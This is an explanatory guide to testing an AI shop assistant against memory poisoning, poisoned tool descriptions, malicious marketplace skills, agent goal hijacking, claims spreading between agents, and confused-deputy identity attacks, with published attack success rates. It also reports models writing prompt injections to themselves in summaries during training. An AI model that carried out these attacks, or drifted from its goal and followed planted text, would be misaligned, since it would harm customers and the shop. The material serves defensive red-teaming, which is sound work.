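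Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used documents to plant false memories about the user. When a later question was related to the false memory, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model, when the aim was to change what the assistant said, and in 3.0% to 66.0% when the aim was to make an agent take some action. For unrelated questions, no rate was above 5%. A red team that tests a planted memory with random questions could therefore conclude that it is harmless.

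The low end for actions probably reflects the stage where the memory is saved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% of the false memories meant to cause actions, while GPT-5.5 saved 91.5%. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of several live products, and ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of them. Because they chose attacks that had already worked in their experiments, this confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

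Defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). Its attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average. One reason is that agents retrieve saved entries without checking where they came from. Pulipaka and colleagues improved the system prompt's warnings against saving memories from outside content. This cut Kimi K2.6's rate of saving such memories from 95.0% to 6.2%, but attacks adapted to the new prompt raised it to 64.6%.

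### Testing a store

A tester first has to show that the attacker could write to the shop's collection. Having an administrator add a false article directly tests only the search and the model. If the supposed attacker is an outsider, the text should arrive by a route open to outsiders, such as an email that the application indexes. The tester should use a copy of the collection so that real customers don't receive the false answers.

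Before planting anything, the tester saves a snapshot of the store and asks a fixed set of questions as a control run. The questions should include several wordings that customers use, since an attack may work only for the exact wording its author expected. A harmless but distinctive claim, such as a returns period of 93 days, makes the planted content easy to recognise.

For each question, the tester records whether the planted chunk reached the context and whether the answer changed. If the attack fails, these records show whether the search or the model stopped it. Testers can also place the chunk directly in the context to estimate how often it changes the answer once retrieved, as long as the report does not present this as the success rate of the whole attack. Memory tests need a new session without the original document and a record of whether the agent saved the false note.

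Afterwards, the tester removes the planted content and compares the store with the snapshot. Deleting an article may leave its chunks in the search index. Memory is harder to clean because an agent that acts on a false note may write new notes about what it did. In A-MEM, about 40% of the retrievals that contained hostile content included such later notes, so deleting the original would not have been enough. If any of this content remains, the next test's results will partly reflect the previous attack.

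Training data needs a different procedure because nobody can delete a document from a finished model. A team that fine-tunes its own model can keep the earlier version, give both versions the same tasks, and compare their replies and tool calls. It should also record the source of each batch of examples and how many examples each source supplied, because a small percentage can still be several hundred examples. Finding no difference is only weak evidence that the data was clean, because the tasks may not have included a backdoor's trigger.

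## Tool attacks

A tool attack exploits the assumption that a tool matches its description. The attacker is usually the tool's supplier, such as the maker of the shop's parcel-tracking plugin.

### One tool call from start to end

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The shop's software has already put each tool's name, description and list of arguments into the model's context. The model chooses the tracking plugin because its description fits the question, and writes a request with the parcel number as the argument. The software sends the request, the plugin's code runs, and the software adds the result to the context. The assistant's reply then passes to another program, here the customer's browser.

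| Stage | What can be false or misused | What should check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the description | The text contains instructions that have nothing to do with the tool's job | The shop, before it installs the tool and after each update |
| Choosing the tool | A malicious tool copies a trusted tool's name or presents itself as the better choice | The software that registers tools, by rejecting duplicate names and unapproved tools |
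| Filling in the arguments | The request contains data the task doesn't need, or names the wrong recipient | A program that compares each request with fixed rules before sending it |
| Running the tool | The code does more than the description says | The machine that runs the code, by limiting the files and network addresses it can reach |
| Returning the result | The result is false, contains instructions or provokes endless further calls | The software that adds results to the context |
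| Passing on the output | A browser, terminal or database executes text that the model wrote | The receiving program |

The last column omits the model because it often detects a suspicious description but is not guaranteed to. Some of these failures belong to other categories. For example, the instruction category covers cases where an uncompromised tool passes on hostile text, and the identity category covers cases where a tool runs with someone else's permissions.

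### Plain language in the supply chain

Under MCP, an application connects to a server, a program that offers tools, and requests a list of them. The server returns each tool's name, description and argument format. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out that the protocol does not limit a description's length or content. The frameworks they examined, which are libraries for building agents, copy the descriptions into the model's context unchanged.

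This design lets an application use a tool that its developers have never seen, because the model can work out from the description when to call it. It also lets the tool's supplier influence the model through the wording of the description. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model reads the description as trusted context, and that traditional software has no equivalent attack. All the descriptions share one context, so a sentence in the tracking plugin's description can change how the assistant uses the refund tool. The plugin needs no malicious code to do this, so a virus scanner would not flag it.

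Two of the seven failure modes that Microsoft added to its taxonomy in June 2026 concern tool attacks. Agentic supply chain compromise covers outside components, such as plugin registries, MCP servers and prompt templates, whose natural-language instructions alter an agent's behaviour without changing any program file. MCP and plugin abuse covers attacks specific to MCP and plugins, including poisoned tool descriptions and malicious servers that override the behaviour of trusted ones. A poisoned description from a public registry fits both categories. Microsoft recommends treating descriptions as code by pinning the version in use and monitoring every change.

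Changes to a plugin matter because a supplier can offer an honest version first and a hostile update later. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of this in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*. Many agent programs let a plugin register hooks, which are commands the program runs automatically at certain events, such as the start of a session. The researchers added hostile hooks to a harmless plugin through an update. In 1,000 runs across seven agent programs, 77.0% produced a confirmed harmful effect, and the model blocked none, because it takes no part in running a hook. The experiment assumed that the victim had installed the plugin and received the update, so 77.0% doesn't measure an ordinary user's risk. Still, the shop can't rely on a better model to protect it from a hostile update.

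### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combined poisoned tool descriptions with 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers and tested 20 model configurations on 1,348 cases. The poisoned tool never ran. Its description was meant to make the model misuse one of the server's legitimate tools, for instance by sending an email to a different address. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. Attacks that changed only an argument in a tool call succeeded most often, at 46.7%, probably because the user had asked for that call anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but still in fewer than 3% of cases.

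The position of the text also mattered. Wang and colleagues moved attacks written for tool results into tool descriptions, where the attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B at most 0.1% of the time. Nothing in these texts connected the hostile action to the user's request. A red team that reused its email injections in a tool description could therefore wrongly conclude that its application resists tool poisoning.

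*MCPTox* also found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, apparently because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%. Newer models don't fit this pattern. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in 12 frameworks on 45 attack scenarios, and attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the combinations that gave a result. The table shows how much the models differed.

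| Model | Share of combinations in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. How each company trains its models therefore seems to matter more than their size or age. However, the scenarios came from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training. The attacks also did not adapt to the target, so 0.4% is not an upper limit.

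Attack success rates from different benchmarks are not interchangeable either. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 60.43% for Qwen3-8B on MCP Security Bench, which also attacks tool parameters and responses. This is well above both of the model's results on *MCPTox*.

These tests mostly use short tasks, and results can differ on longer ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, gave agents a 20-round task and a poisoned description that told them to call a malicious tool whenever a certain damaged piece of text appeared. For most models, the attack's success rate fell close to zero in later rounds. The agents seem to have stopped mentioning the condition in their reasoning as the context grew. When the researchers began the reasoning with a reference to the condition, the attack worked again. They then built an optimised attack that kept working across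 rounds. A short test can overstate the danger of a simple attack, but an agent that resists a simple attack in a long test may still be vulnerable to an optimised one.

### Whose job it is to check

The frameworks did little to stop the attacks. Nine of the twelve had overall success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate check on tool descriptions in any framework's code. The two lowest rates were side effects of other design choices. Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that copied an honest tool's name. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Smolagents, which had the highest rate (34.4%), presents tools to the model as program code and applies few checks to tool calls.

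Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The developers of the MCP software kit said that the application should review tool calls. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft said that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, and the maker of Haystack expects users to vet servers as they would any outside service.

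The vendors are partly right, since a company that installs a hostile server has already let an attacker in, and a framework can't determine which instructions are legitimate. But a poisoned description also affects tools from other suppliers, and the framework is well placed to detect that a description has changed since its approval. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner caught only 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, so checking the wording alone isn't enough. For now, the shop has to assume that nobody else has checked its plugins.

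Better models also help less when the weakness is in how tools are registered. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested malicious tools in the browser with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks on the registration mechanism got the malicious tool called 82% to 100% of the time, about as often as with older models. Attacks that relied on the wording of the tool's description succeeded 0% to 78% of the time, depending on the attack and the model.

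### What happened with OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and connects to email, messaging apps and files. Users extend it with skills (packages of written instructions and sometimes code) from a marketplace called ClawHub. The agent became popular in late January 2026. Microsoft reports that an audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities and that the marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, but it cites no source for either figure.

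Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* also reports the 512 findings, eight critical, without naming the auditor. *Medium article audit*, a page that reviews security claims about the agent, traces the number to an automated scan called Argus, posted as a GitHub issue. It concludes that none of the eight critical findings was exploitable as described. The page refers readers to an analysis named after Claude Opus 4.5, so a model may have done much of that review too. The 512 is therefore best read as a count of scanner alerts rather than confirmed weaknesses.

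OpenClaw says it received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It also says it rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. The project has an interest in calling reports invalid, but even by its own count it had hundreds of real flaws.

The figure of 336 is close to a count by the security company Koi. Its *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. The audit found 341 malicious skills (12%), of which 335 seemed to come from a single campaign. Most posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and asked the user to first install an extra program that stole passwords and other data. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824 (about 8%).

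Other counts differ widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reports that researcher Paul McCarty found 386 malicious skills in early February, while *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, classified only 49 of 2,556 skills as likely malicious. The marketplace was changing quickly and the investigators used different methods, so a total means little without its date, the number of skills examined and the definition of malicious.

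The investigation by MITRE (2026) describes four cases and identifies seven new techniques for ATLAS. It does not include the figures 512 or 336. In one case, a tool attack, researchers published a demonstration skill with a hidden prompt that could run any code on the user's machine. They exploited flaws in an interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it recorded over 4,000 downloads within an hour. The other cases involved control panels left open to the internet, a malicious link that took over the agent, and a web page with an indirect prompt injection. MITRE dates the malicious link to 1 February and credits a security researcher, but Microsoft includes that flaw among the 512 from the earlier audit.

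ClawHub then added automatic screening. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills there that the screening had not blocked between February and May. Three delivered ordinary malware, and the other two did harm through the agent's normal work. One of these two, money-radar, offered advice on financial products. Its instructions made the agent fetch a product list from the publisher's server and always recommend links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so a user who inspected the skill at installation could not know what it would recommend later.

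### When another program acts on the output

A model's output can do damage in the software that receives it. Suppose the shop's staff read summaries of complaints on an internal web page. If a summary contains program code and the page doesn't treat it as plain text, an employee's browser may run the code with that employee's login. Similarly, a terminal may execute a harmful command the assistant suggested, or a database may run a harmful query it wrote. The tester records this fault in the mechanism field, as with the last step of EchoLeak.

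The receiving program has an ordinary flaw, and standard repairs work, such as having the web page display code as text or making the database account read-only. But the attacker reaches the program differently. In a conventional attack, the malicious characters usually arrive in the attacker's own input, where a developer can look for them. A model can turn a request in plain English into a working command, so the email need not contain any code.

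The purpose of some products is to execute the model's output. If the shop's managers ask the assistant for sales figures and it writes the database queries, the database can't reject them all. Parameterised queries protect an application when the model supplies only a value, such as an order number, but not when it writes the whole query. In that case, the shop has to limit what any query can do.

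A similar fault can exist inside a tool. Yang and colleagues point out that an MCP server is ordinary code with ordinary flaws, such as command injection, in which a program executes part of its input. If the tracking plugin has this flaw, a customer could exploit it by entering a command as the parcel number. Even though the plugin's maker meant no harm, this is still a tool step because the plugin acts contrary to its description.

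### A harmless tool with a harmful purpose

To decide whether an attack belongs in the tool category, a tester can ask whether it would still work if a supplier the shop fully trusts had written every tool. If it would, the category doesn't apply. For example, if a stranger's email makes the assistant pay an improper refund, the refund tool has worked as described. The failure is that the model followed the email, so this is an instruction attack. When a thief uses a customer's password, the tools also work as described, but this is an identity attack.

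The answer is different for the attacks in *MCPTox*. A legitimate tool does the damage there too, but the attacks would fail without another tool's poisoned description. The tester therefore assigns the first step to the tool with the poisoned description and records the legitimate tool as the means of harm.

The money-radar skill is harder to classify because it contained no hidden code and anyone could read its instructions. It counts as a tool attack because its publisher presented it as an adviser while using it to serve the publisher's own interests. If the publisher had clearly disclosed in the listing that the skill recommends only products that pay commission, users might still have regretted installing it, but they would have received what they were promised and no trust assumption would have failed.

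### What a test should observe

A model can recognise an attack and still carry it out. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 10 combinations. In four of these, the model identified the text as a prompt injection before making the harmful call, so a grader that read only the model's commentary would have wrongly recorded them as successful defences.

Harmful calls also differ in how strongly they show that an attack worked. *MCPTox* counted a success when the model proposed the harmful call, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli let the calls run and set up a server to receive stolen data. Of their 2,113 successes, 12.1% delivered the planted secret to that server and another 23.0% contacted it without the secret. In the remaining 64.9%, the only evidence was that the software had sent a harmful call. The share with confirmed theft understates the danger, because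 about half of all the successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which only logged them. A real attacker would have received any data in those calls.

Even with a record of executed calls, a grader can reach the wrong verdict if it can also see which runs were poisoned. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, re-examined their own experiment, in which the grading program had labels showing which runs contained poisoned descriptions. It counted the same permitted pair of calls as harmless in a clean run and as a successful attack in a poisoned one. When they graded only on the executed calls, what the user had authorised and where the data went, 58 supposed attacks were harmless, authorised work. Three transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding remained. A team can test its own grader by swapping the labels on a few runs, since the verdicts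 should not change.

Ahmed and Abbas also found that their 10,200 runs contained only 180 different requests. They had switched off randomness in the models, so repeating a request produced the same answer and added no evidence about other situations.

To test the tracking plugin, the shop's red team could invent a customer whose phone number appears nowhere else. It would then ask about a parcel and save each request with its arguments, the plugin's network traffic, and the order and payment records before and after. If the phone number appears in a request to the plugin, it has leaked, whatever the assistant told the customer. The network traffic and the state of the machine matter because hooks like those Li and colleagues tested never appear in the conversation. The team should also save the plugin's version and the exact text of its description, and repeat the test when either changes.

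## Agent attacks

An agent attack changes an agent's goal or working state during a multi-step task. Working state is everything the agent has built up so far, such as its plan, its notes and the results it has accepted as true. The harm usually comes some steps after the change, and each step in between can look right on its own.

### Goals, sessions and spread

In goal hijacking, an attacker replaces the goal of an agent's task with a similar one. Microsoft distinguishes this from taking over the whole agent, because a hijacked agent still works normally, but towards the wrong goal. Suppose the shop's assistant has to settle a complaint about a kettle under the returns policy. Over several emails, the customer keeps mentioning the bad review they are about to write, until the assistant treats preventing the review as its job. It offers a voucher, then free delivery, then a partial refund.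 The shop allows each of these separately, but it would not have approved all three for a working kettle.

In session contamination, content that enters early in a session biases the agent's later steps without changing its goal, and no single step triggers a safety control. For example, a customer mentions in passing that the courier has already confirmed the damage. The assistant records this as a fact in its case notes, so it later skips the photo check.

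An error or planted text spreads when a second agent relies on it and passes it on. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of reliance, under which an agent has adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without it. Suppose the shop adds a second agent that approves refunds and a third that keeps the accounts. If the second agent approves a refund because the notes say the damage is confirmed, it has adopted the claim. If it then tells the third agent that the damage is confirmed, the claim has spread. None of these agents lies about who it is, which would be an identity attack.

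### Testing a whole task

The contaminated session might run as follows.

| Step | What the assistant does | Its case notes afterwards | What a check of this step alone finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the customer's email | Courier confirmed the damage | An ordinary summary |
| 2 | Looks up the order | One kettle, delivered last week | A correct lookup |
| 3 | Reads the returns policy | Refund requires evidence of damage | A correct reading |
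| 4 | Compares the case with the policy | Evidence requirement met | A conclusion that fits the notes |
| 5 | Pays the refund | Case closed | A payment within the limit |

The mistake is in step 1, where the notes left out the words "the customer says". This run would pass a test that grades only the final reply, and it would also pass one that gives the model a hostile email and grades its next response. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark whose attacks take between 4.5 and 23 tool calls on average, makes the same point about long runs, where the safety of an action may depend on something that entered the context many turns earlier.

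Short tests are becoming less able to distinguish between models, since OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, according to *GPT-Red*. Developers have begun to look for failures that emerge over longer tasks. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI trained an automated attacker to push its browser agent into harmful workflows with many steps. *ECLIPSE* (2026) introduces 120 long malicious tasks, with 198 tools, to test whether an injected goal survives repeated rounds of planning.

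The record of a whole-task test starts with the goal in the words of the shop and the customer, because the agent's restatement may already reflect a changed goal. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, advises comparing the agent's current goal with the user's original intent at each important decision.

The record also needs every intermediate state. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a full trace as four items per step: the user's instruction, the agent's action, what the environment returned, and the agent's response. For the shop's assistant, the tester should add the case notes and any summaries. When a long session nears the context limit, agent software has the model summarise it, and later steps read the summary instead of the original. Programmer Simon Willison highlights a 2026 report in which OpenAI caught some of its models writing prompt injections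 to themselves in such summaries during training. No outsider had planted the injections, so a search of the incoming emails would not have found the cause.

Finally, the tester has to find where the run changed course. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) records how many tool calls pass before planted content first shows in a run, but the run can change course before then. The tester can find this point more reliably by comparing the run with a clean control run and looking for the first state that differs. The tester then corrects that state in the contaminated run and lets the agent continue. If the refund no longer goes out, the tester has found the right point.

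Some goals allow a measurement at every step. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave agents a simulated investment fund and told them to maximise profit, while messages pressed them to favour low emissions. They measured drift at step t as

GD(t) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − M) / T

where G is the money in investments that fit the goal, M the money in those that go against it, and T the total budget. An agent with three-quarters of its money in the right place scores 0.25. The score describes the current holdings and not the whole history, so it falls again if the agent recovers.

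### Experiments on long tasks

Jiang and colleagues ran 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments, using an attacking program that could take between 5 and 20 turns. Overall success rates ranged from 28.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81.5% against Qwen-3. Newer models resist ordinary injections far better, so the differences in success rate between attacks are more informative than the rates themselves.

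In one attack, text on web pages gradually pushed a shopping agent away from its task of choosing cheap products and towards something else, such as a particular brand. This worked against GPT-5.1 in 73.7% of cases and against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 5.3%. In another, the attacker split a harmful request into parts and linked them to the user's task through plausible intermediate actions. Against GPT-5.1, a single injected message succeeded in 2.08% of cases and the staged version in 21.5%. Part of that tenfold increase probably comes from adaptation rather than length, because the single message was a stock text, while the attacking program rewrote the staged version as it went. Staging made little difference for Gemini 3 Flash (41.0% against 43.1%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both versions every time.

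The same Claude model did much worse when a malicious user asked for a series of harmless tool calls that added up to a harmful result. This attack succeeded in 73.3% of cases, compared with 27.2% for attempts to persuade the model to do the whole task. The model evaluated each request separately, and each was acceptable on its own.

Goal drift has become rarer in fresh sessions. *Technical Report* (2025), by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, found that every agent it tested drifted to some degree. In the update by Menon and colleagues, all the models except the old GPT-4o-mini held their goal for 30 steps under pressure. Each model then took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift over the next ten steps, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently held to the original goal. The shop would create the same situation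 if a cheap model handled new complaints and passed the difficult ones, with their history, to a better model.

Contamination also depends on the model and on how the false content is presented. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, introduced a falsehood a third of the way into 15-turn chats, with 500 sessions per model. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted it, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 264 sessions and GLM-4.5-Air in 182. GLM returned to the truth in 94.5% of its affected sessions, but about a quarter of the affected Gemini sessions had not recovered by the end. Gemini adopted the falsehood in 23.5% of later turns when the user cited a source for it, and in 68.2% when it looked like a verified search result. The chats covered general facts such as arithmetic and geography, which a model can check against its own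 knowledge, but it cannot check in this way whether a courier inspected a kettle.

### Experiments with several agents

Xie and colleagues planted one plausible but outdated notice in the instructions of the first agent in six common multi-agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. Outsiders can't normally write to an agent's instructions, so this test measures how far a claim spreads once one agent trusts it. When the researchers attacked through ordinary messages, a bare false claim corrupted the final product in at most 3.3% of runs on LangChain, one of the six frameworks, while the same kind of claim presented as company policy did so in 85.0% to 96.7%.

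Their model of the process explains why reviewers help so little. An agent that receives a claim from k other agents in a given round adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − β)^k, where β is the chance that any one of them convinces it. The researchers estimated β at 0.37 for groups in which all agents talk to each other, so one agent convinces another 37% of the time and three do so 75% of the time, even if all three are repeating the same email. A claim spreads at first if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected and δ is the rate at which they drop the claim. In a fully connected group of five, ρ is 4, so βρ is about 1.5, while the estimate for δ was only 0.025.

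But errors don't always grow. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 experiments in which models revised each other's answers. In chains of three agents, the error score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Those errors were the models' own mistakes on general topics, which the next model could often correct. A planted claim about the shop's business is harder to correct because the other agents have nothing to compare it with.

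Planted goals, like planted facts, can spread between agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one a belief to promote. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily. In chains of up to ten agents, the message often changed along the way, sometimes until little of the original belief remained. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

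*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports much wider spread among assistants that never communicate directly. An assistant reads a planted file, keeps the attacker's goal in its memory, and writes it into the next file it produces. Somebody else's assistant then reads that file. The researchers simulated 36 workflows, some in customer support, with 3 to 12 assistants each, and three larger workflows with 30.

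| Model | Assistants that took on the goal (3 to 12 per workflow) | Runs that reached the fourth assistant in a chain | Assistants reached (30 per workflow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

The attacker had considerable advantages. The researchers tuned the attack to each model, which took 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and every assistant in a workflow ran the same model. The main version also needed the assistants to send their files to a service that the attacker controlled, so a company that restricts outgoing connections would block it. Still, the danger can also arise outside experiments designed to produce it. The same paper cites an OpenAI report that injections which copy themselves into emails, files and Slack messages emerged while the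 company was training its models against attacks, though they affected only simulated tools.

### Microsoft's year of engagements

Evidence from deployed products is scarcer. Based on twelve months of engagements against agentic systems, Microsoft's red team describes session contamination and gradual escalation as highly effective and difficult to detect. Neither the planted content nor any later step was clearly abnormal by itself, so detection required analysing behaviour over the whole session, which most of the systems did not do. Injection through outside content was the most reliable way in, and the team often combined it with memory poisoning. Microsoft also reports that human approval steps failed very frequently.

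These findings come from one company, which reports frequencies in words rather than counts. A reader can't tell whether "high frequency" means a third of the engagements or nearly all of them, or how many systems the team tested. The findings are good evidence that these attacks work outside the laboratory, but the shop can't use them to estimate how likely an attack is to work against its assistant.

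### Whether this is only a longer injection

A sceptic could object that the agent category merely adds steps to instruction attacks, because in both cases text from someone without authority enters the context and the model acts on it, whether at once or ten steps later. Some researchers classify the attacks this way. *ARGUS* (2026) treats the persistence of hostile content across steps as part of prompt injection. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) puts behaviour that shifts over a long chat under unintentional prompt injection, though its categories are not meant to be mutually exclusive.

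Defences against prompt injection can stop many staged attacks on agents. *ROPE* (2026) describes a defence that tracks where each value in a tool call came from. With three different models, it stopped every staged injection from *AgentLAB* that it was tested on, because spreading an attack over several steps doesn't change the origin of a value. Even a simple detector that checked each tool result for instructions cut the success rate of the gradual shopping attack on GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 7.8%, so single steps in these attacks were evidently detectable. Defenders should therefore secure the point of entry first, and a red team that finds a successful injection shouldn't count it again as an agent attack just because the task had ten steps.

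Models that rank instructions well don't always resist drift, which suggests that agent attacks are more than instruction attacks. Menon and colleagues tested instruction ranking by giving models a system instruction and a contradictory user message. Qwen3-235B followed the system instruction more reliably than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it readily inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very poorly on the ranking test but resisted drift better than Qwen in several settings. Each experiment had only ten runs, and results differed in a second environment, a hospital emergency room. Even so, a good score on instruction ranking is weak evidence that an agent's working state is safe.

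When an attack takes effect after a delay, removing its original source may not be enough to repair the damage. As with saved memory, deleting the customer's email leaves the notes based on it in place. In one of the 30-assistant simulations, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, so clearing one assistant's memory would not have stopped the spread.

When an attack can spread between agents, its effect depends on which agent receives the text as well as on what the text contains. On LangGraph, another framework that Xie and colleagues tested, an error planted in the supervising agent reached the whole system, while one planted in a subordinate agent reached only 9.7% of it. Testing either agent alone could not have shown this difference.

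A tester can settle individual cases by restarting the run just before the harmful step, with the attacker's text removed but the agent's notes and plans left in place. If the assistant no longer pays the refund, the step was an instruction attack. If it still pays, the working state caused the harm and the step belongs to the agent category.

The distinction also affects which limits the shop sets. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* argues for containment, using the example of a support agent that can grant refunds. A limit on each refund contains the damage from a single bad decision. If an attacker hijacks the agent's goal, however, the agent may give away a voucher, free delivery and a partial refund, so the shop needs a limit on the total it gives away per complaint.

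## Identity attacks

An identity attack makes an application act with the authority of the wrong party. The request and the action can both be ordinary, but the person who benefits from the action has no right to it.

### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

Authentication establishes who is asking, for instance with a password. Authorisation determines what that person may do, and delegation determines what an agent may do on the person's behalf. When a shop employee logs in to the order system and opens an order, the system checks the login and then the employee's permissions. It has no delegation to check because no agent is acting for the employee.

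The support assistant blurs authentication, authorisation and delegation if it works through one powerful account. For example, the shop might let that account read every order because any customer might write in. The order system then authenticates the assistant, no matter who is chatting with it, and authorises every lookup. It has no information about which customer a lookup is for, so it has no delegation to check. Only the model's tendency to follow a line in the system prompt keeps one customer from getting another's address.

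Programs usually identify themselves with secret strings instead of passwords. An API key gives a program access to a service and identifies the account to charge. An OAuth token lets one application use a person's account at another service without the person's password. Most keys and tokens work for anyone who has them, including an attacker who steals a copy.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The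 operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to change them, even though the user did not.

Hardy traces the problem to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler had its user's permissions as well as its own, and no way to specify which to use. Its code was correct when written and became dangerous only when Tymshare added the permission. An assistant that only quotes help articles has little authority to misuse, but the shop could make the same mistake, without changing the model or the prompt, by connecting the assistant to an account that can read every order.

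Tymshare first changed the system so that the compiler could choose between its two authorities for each request. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file were already complicated. Hardy instead recommends capabilities, which are references that identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without a capability for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to it.

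A paragraph of text can be enough to confuse an agent. Identra's *What is the confused deputy problem?* cites a 2025 case in which a hostile bug report on GitHub made an agent publish data from private projects that the agent could access but the report's author could not. That attack began with hostile instructions, but a deputy can also misuse its authority without any hostile text.

### One customer's request, another customer's order

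Suppose Ana logs in to the shop and asks where order 5121 is going. The order belongs to Ben, and Ana has changed one digit of her own order number, by mistake or on purpose. The model passes the number to the order lookup. The lookup runs under an account that may read every order, so it returns Ben's address, which the assistant gives to Ana. Better training against prompt injection wouldn't prevent this, because Ana's request contains no injected instructions.

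The shop can prevent this by permitting only actions that the customer, the agent and the task all allow:

permitted actions = customer's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ stands for the overlap between sets. If Ana's task is a complaint about a broken kettle, the rule gives these results.

| Action | Ana's permissions | Assistant's permissions | Task's permissions | Result |
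|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Ana's kettle order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Read Ben's order | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read Ana's orders from last year | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Change the email address on Ana's account | Yes | No | No | Refused |

The last two refusals cost Ana little, and they limit what an attacker gains by hijacking the assistant during her complaint.

A literal reading of the rule would block every refund, because no customer may pay money out of the shop's account. Ana's permission therefore has to be the right to claim a refund on her own orders, while the authority to pay comes from the shop. The payment service should check both.

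A program has to enforce the rule using facts that the model can't change. If the model fills in the customer number for each lookup, a hostile email could cause it to fill in Ben's. The surrounding software should take the number from Ana's login instead. It could also give the assistant a token that gives access only to Ana's orders and expires with her session, much like Hardy's capability. Complaints by email are harder to handle because a sender's address is weak proof of identity. The shop may have to ask those customers to log in before the assistant discusses an order.

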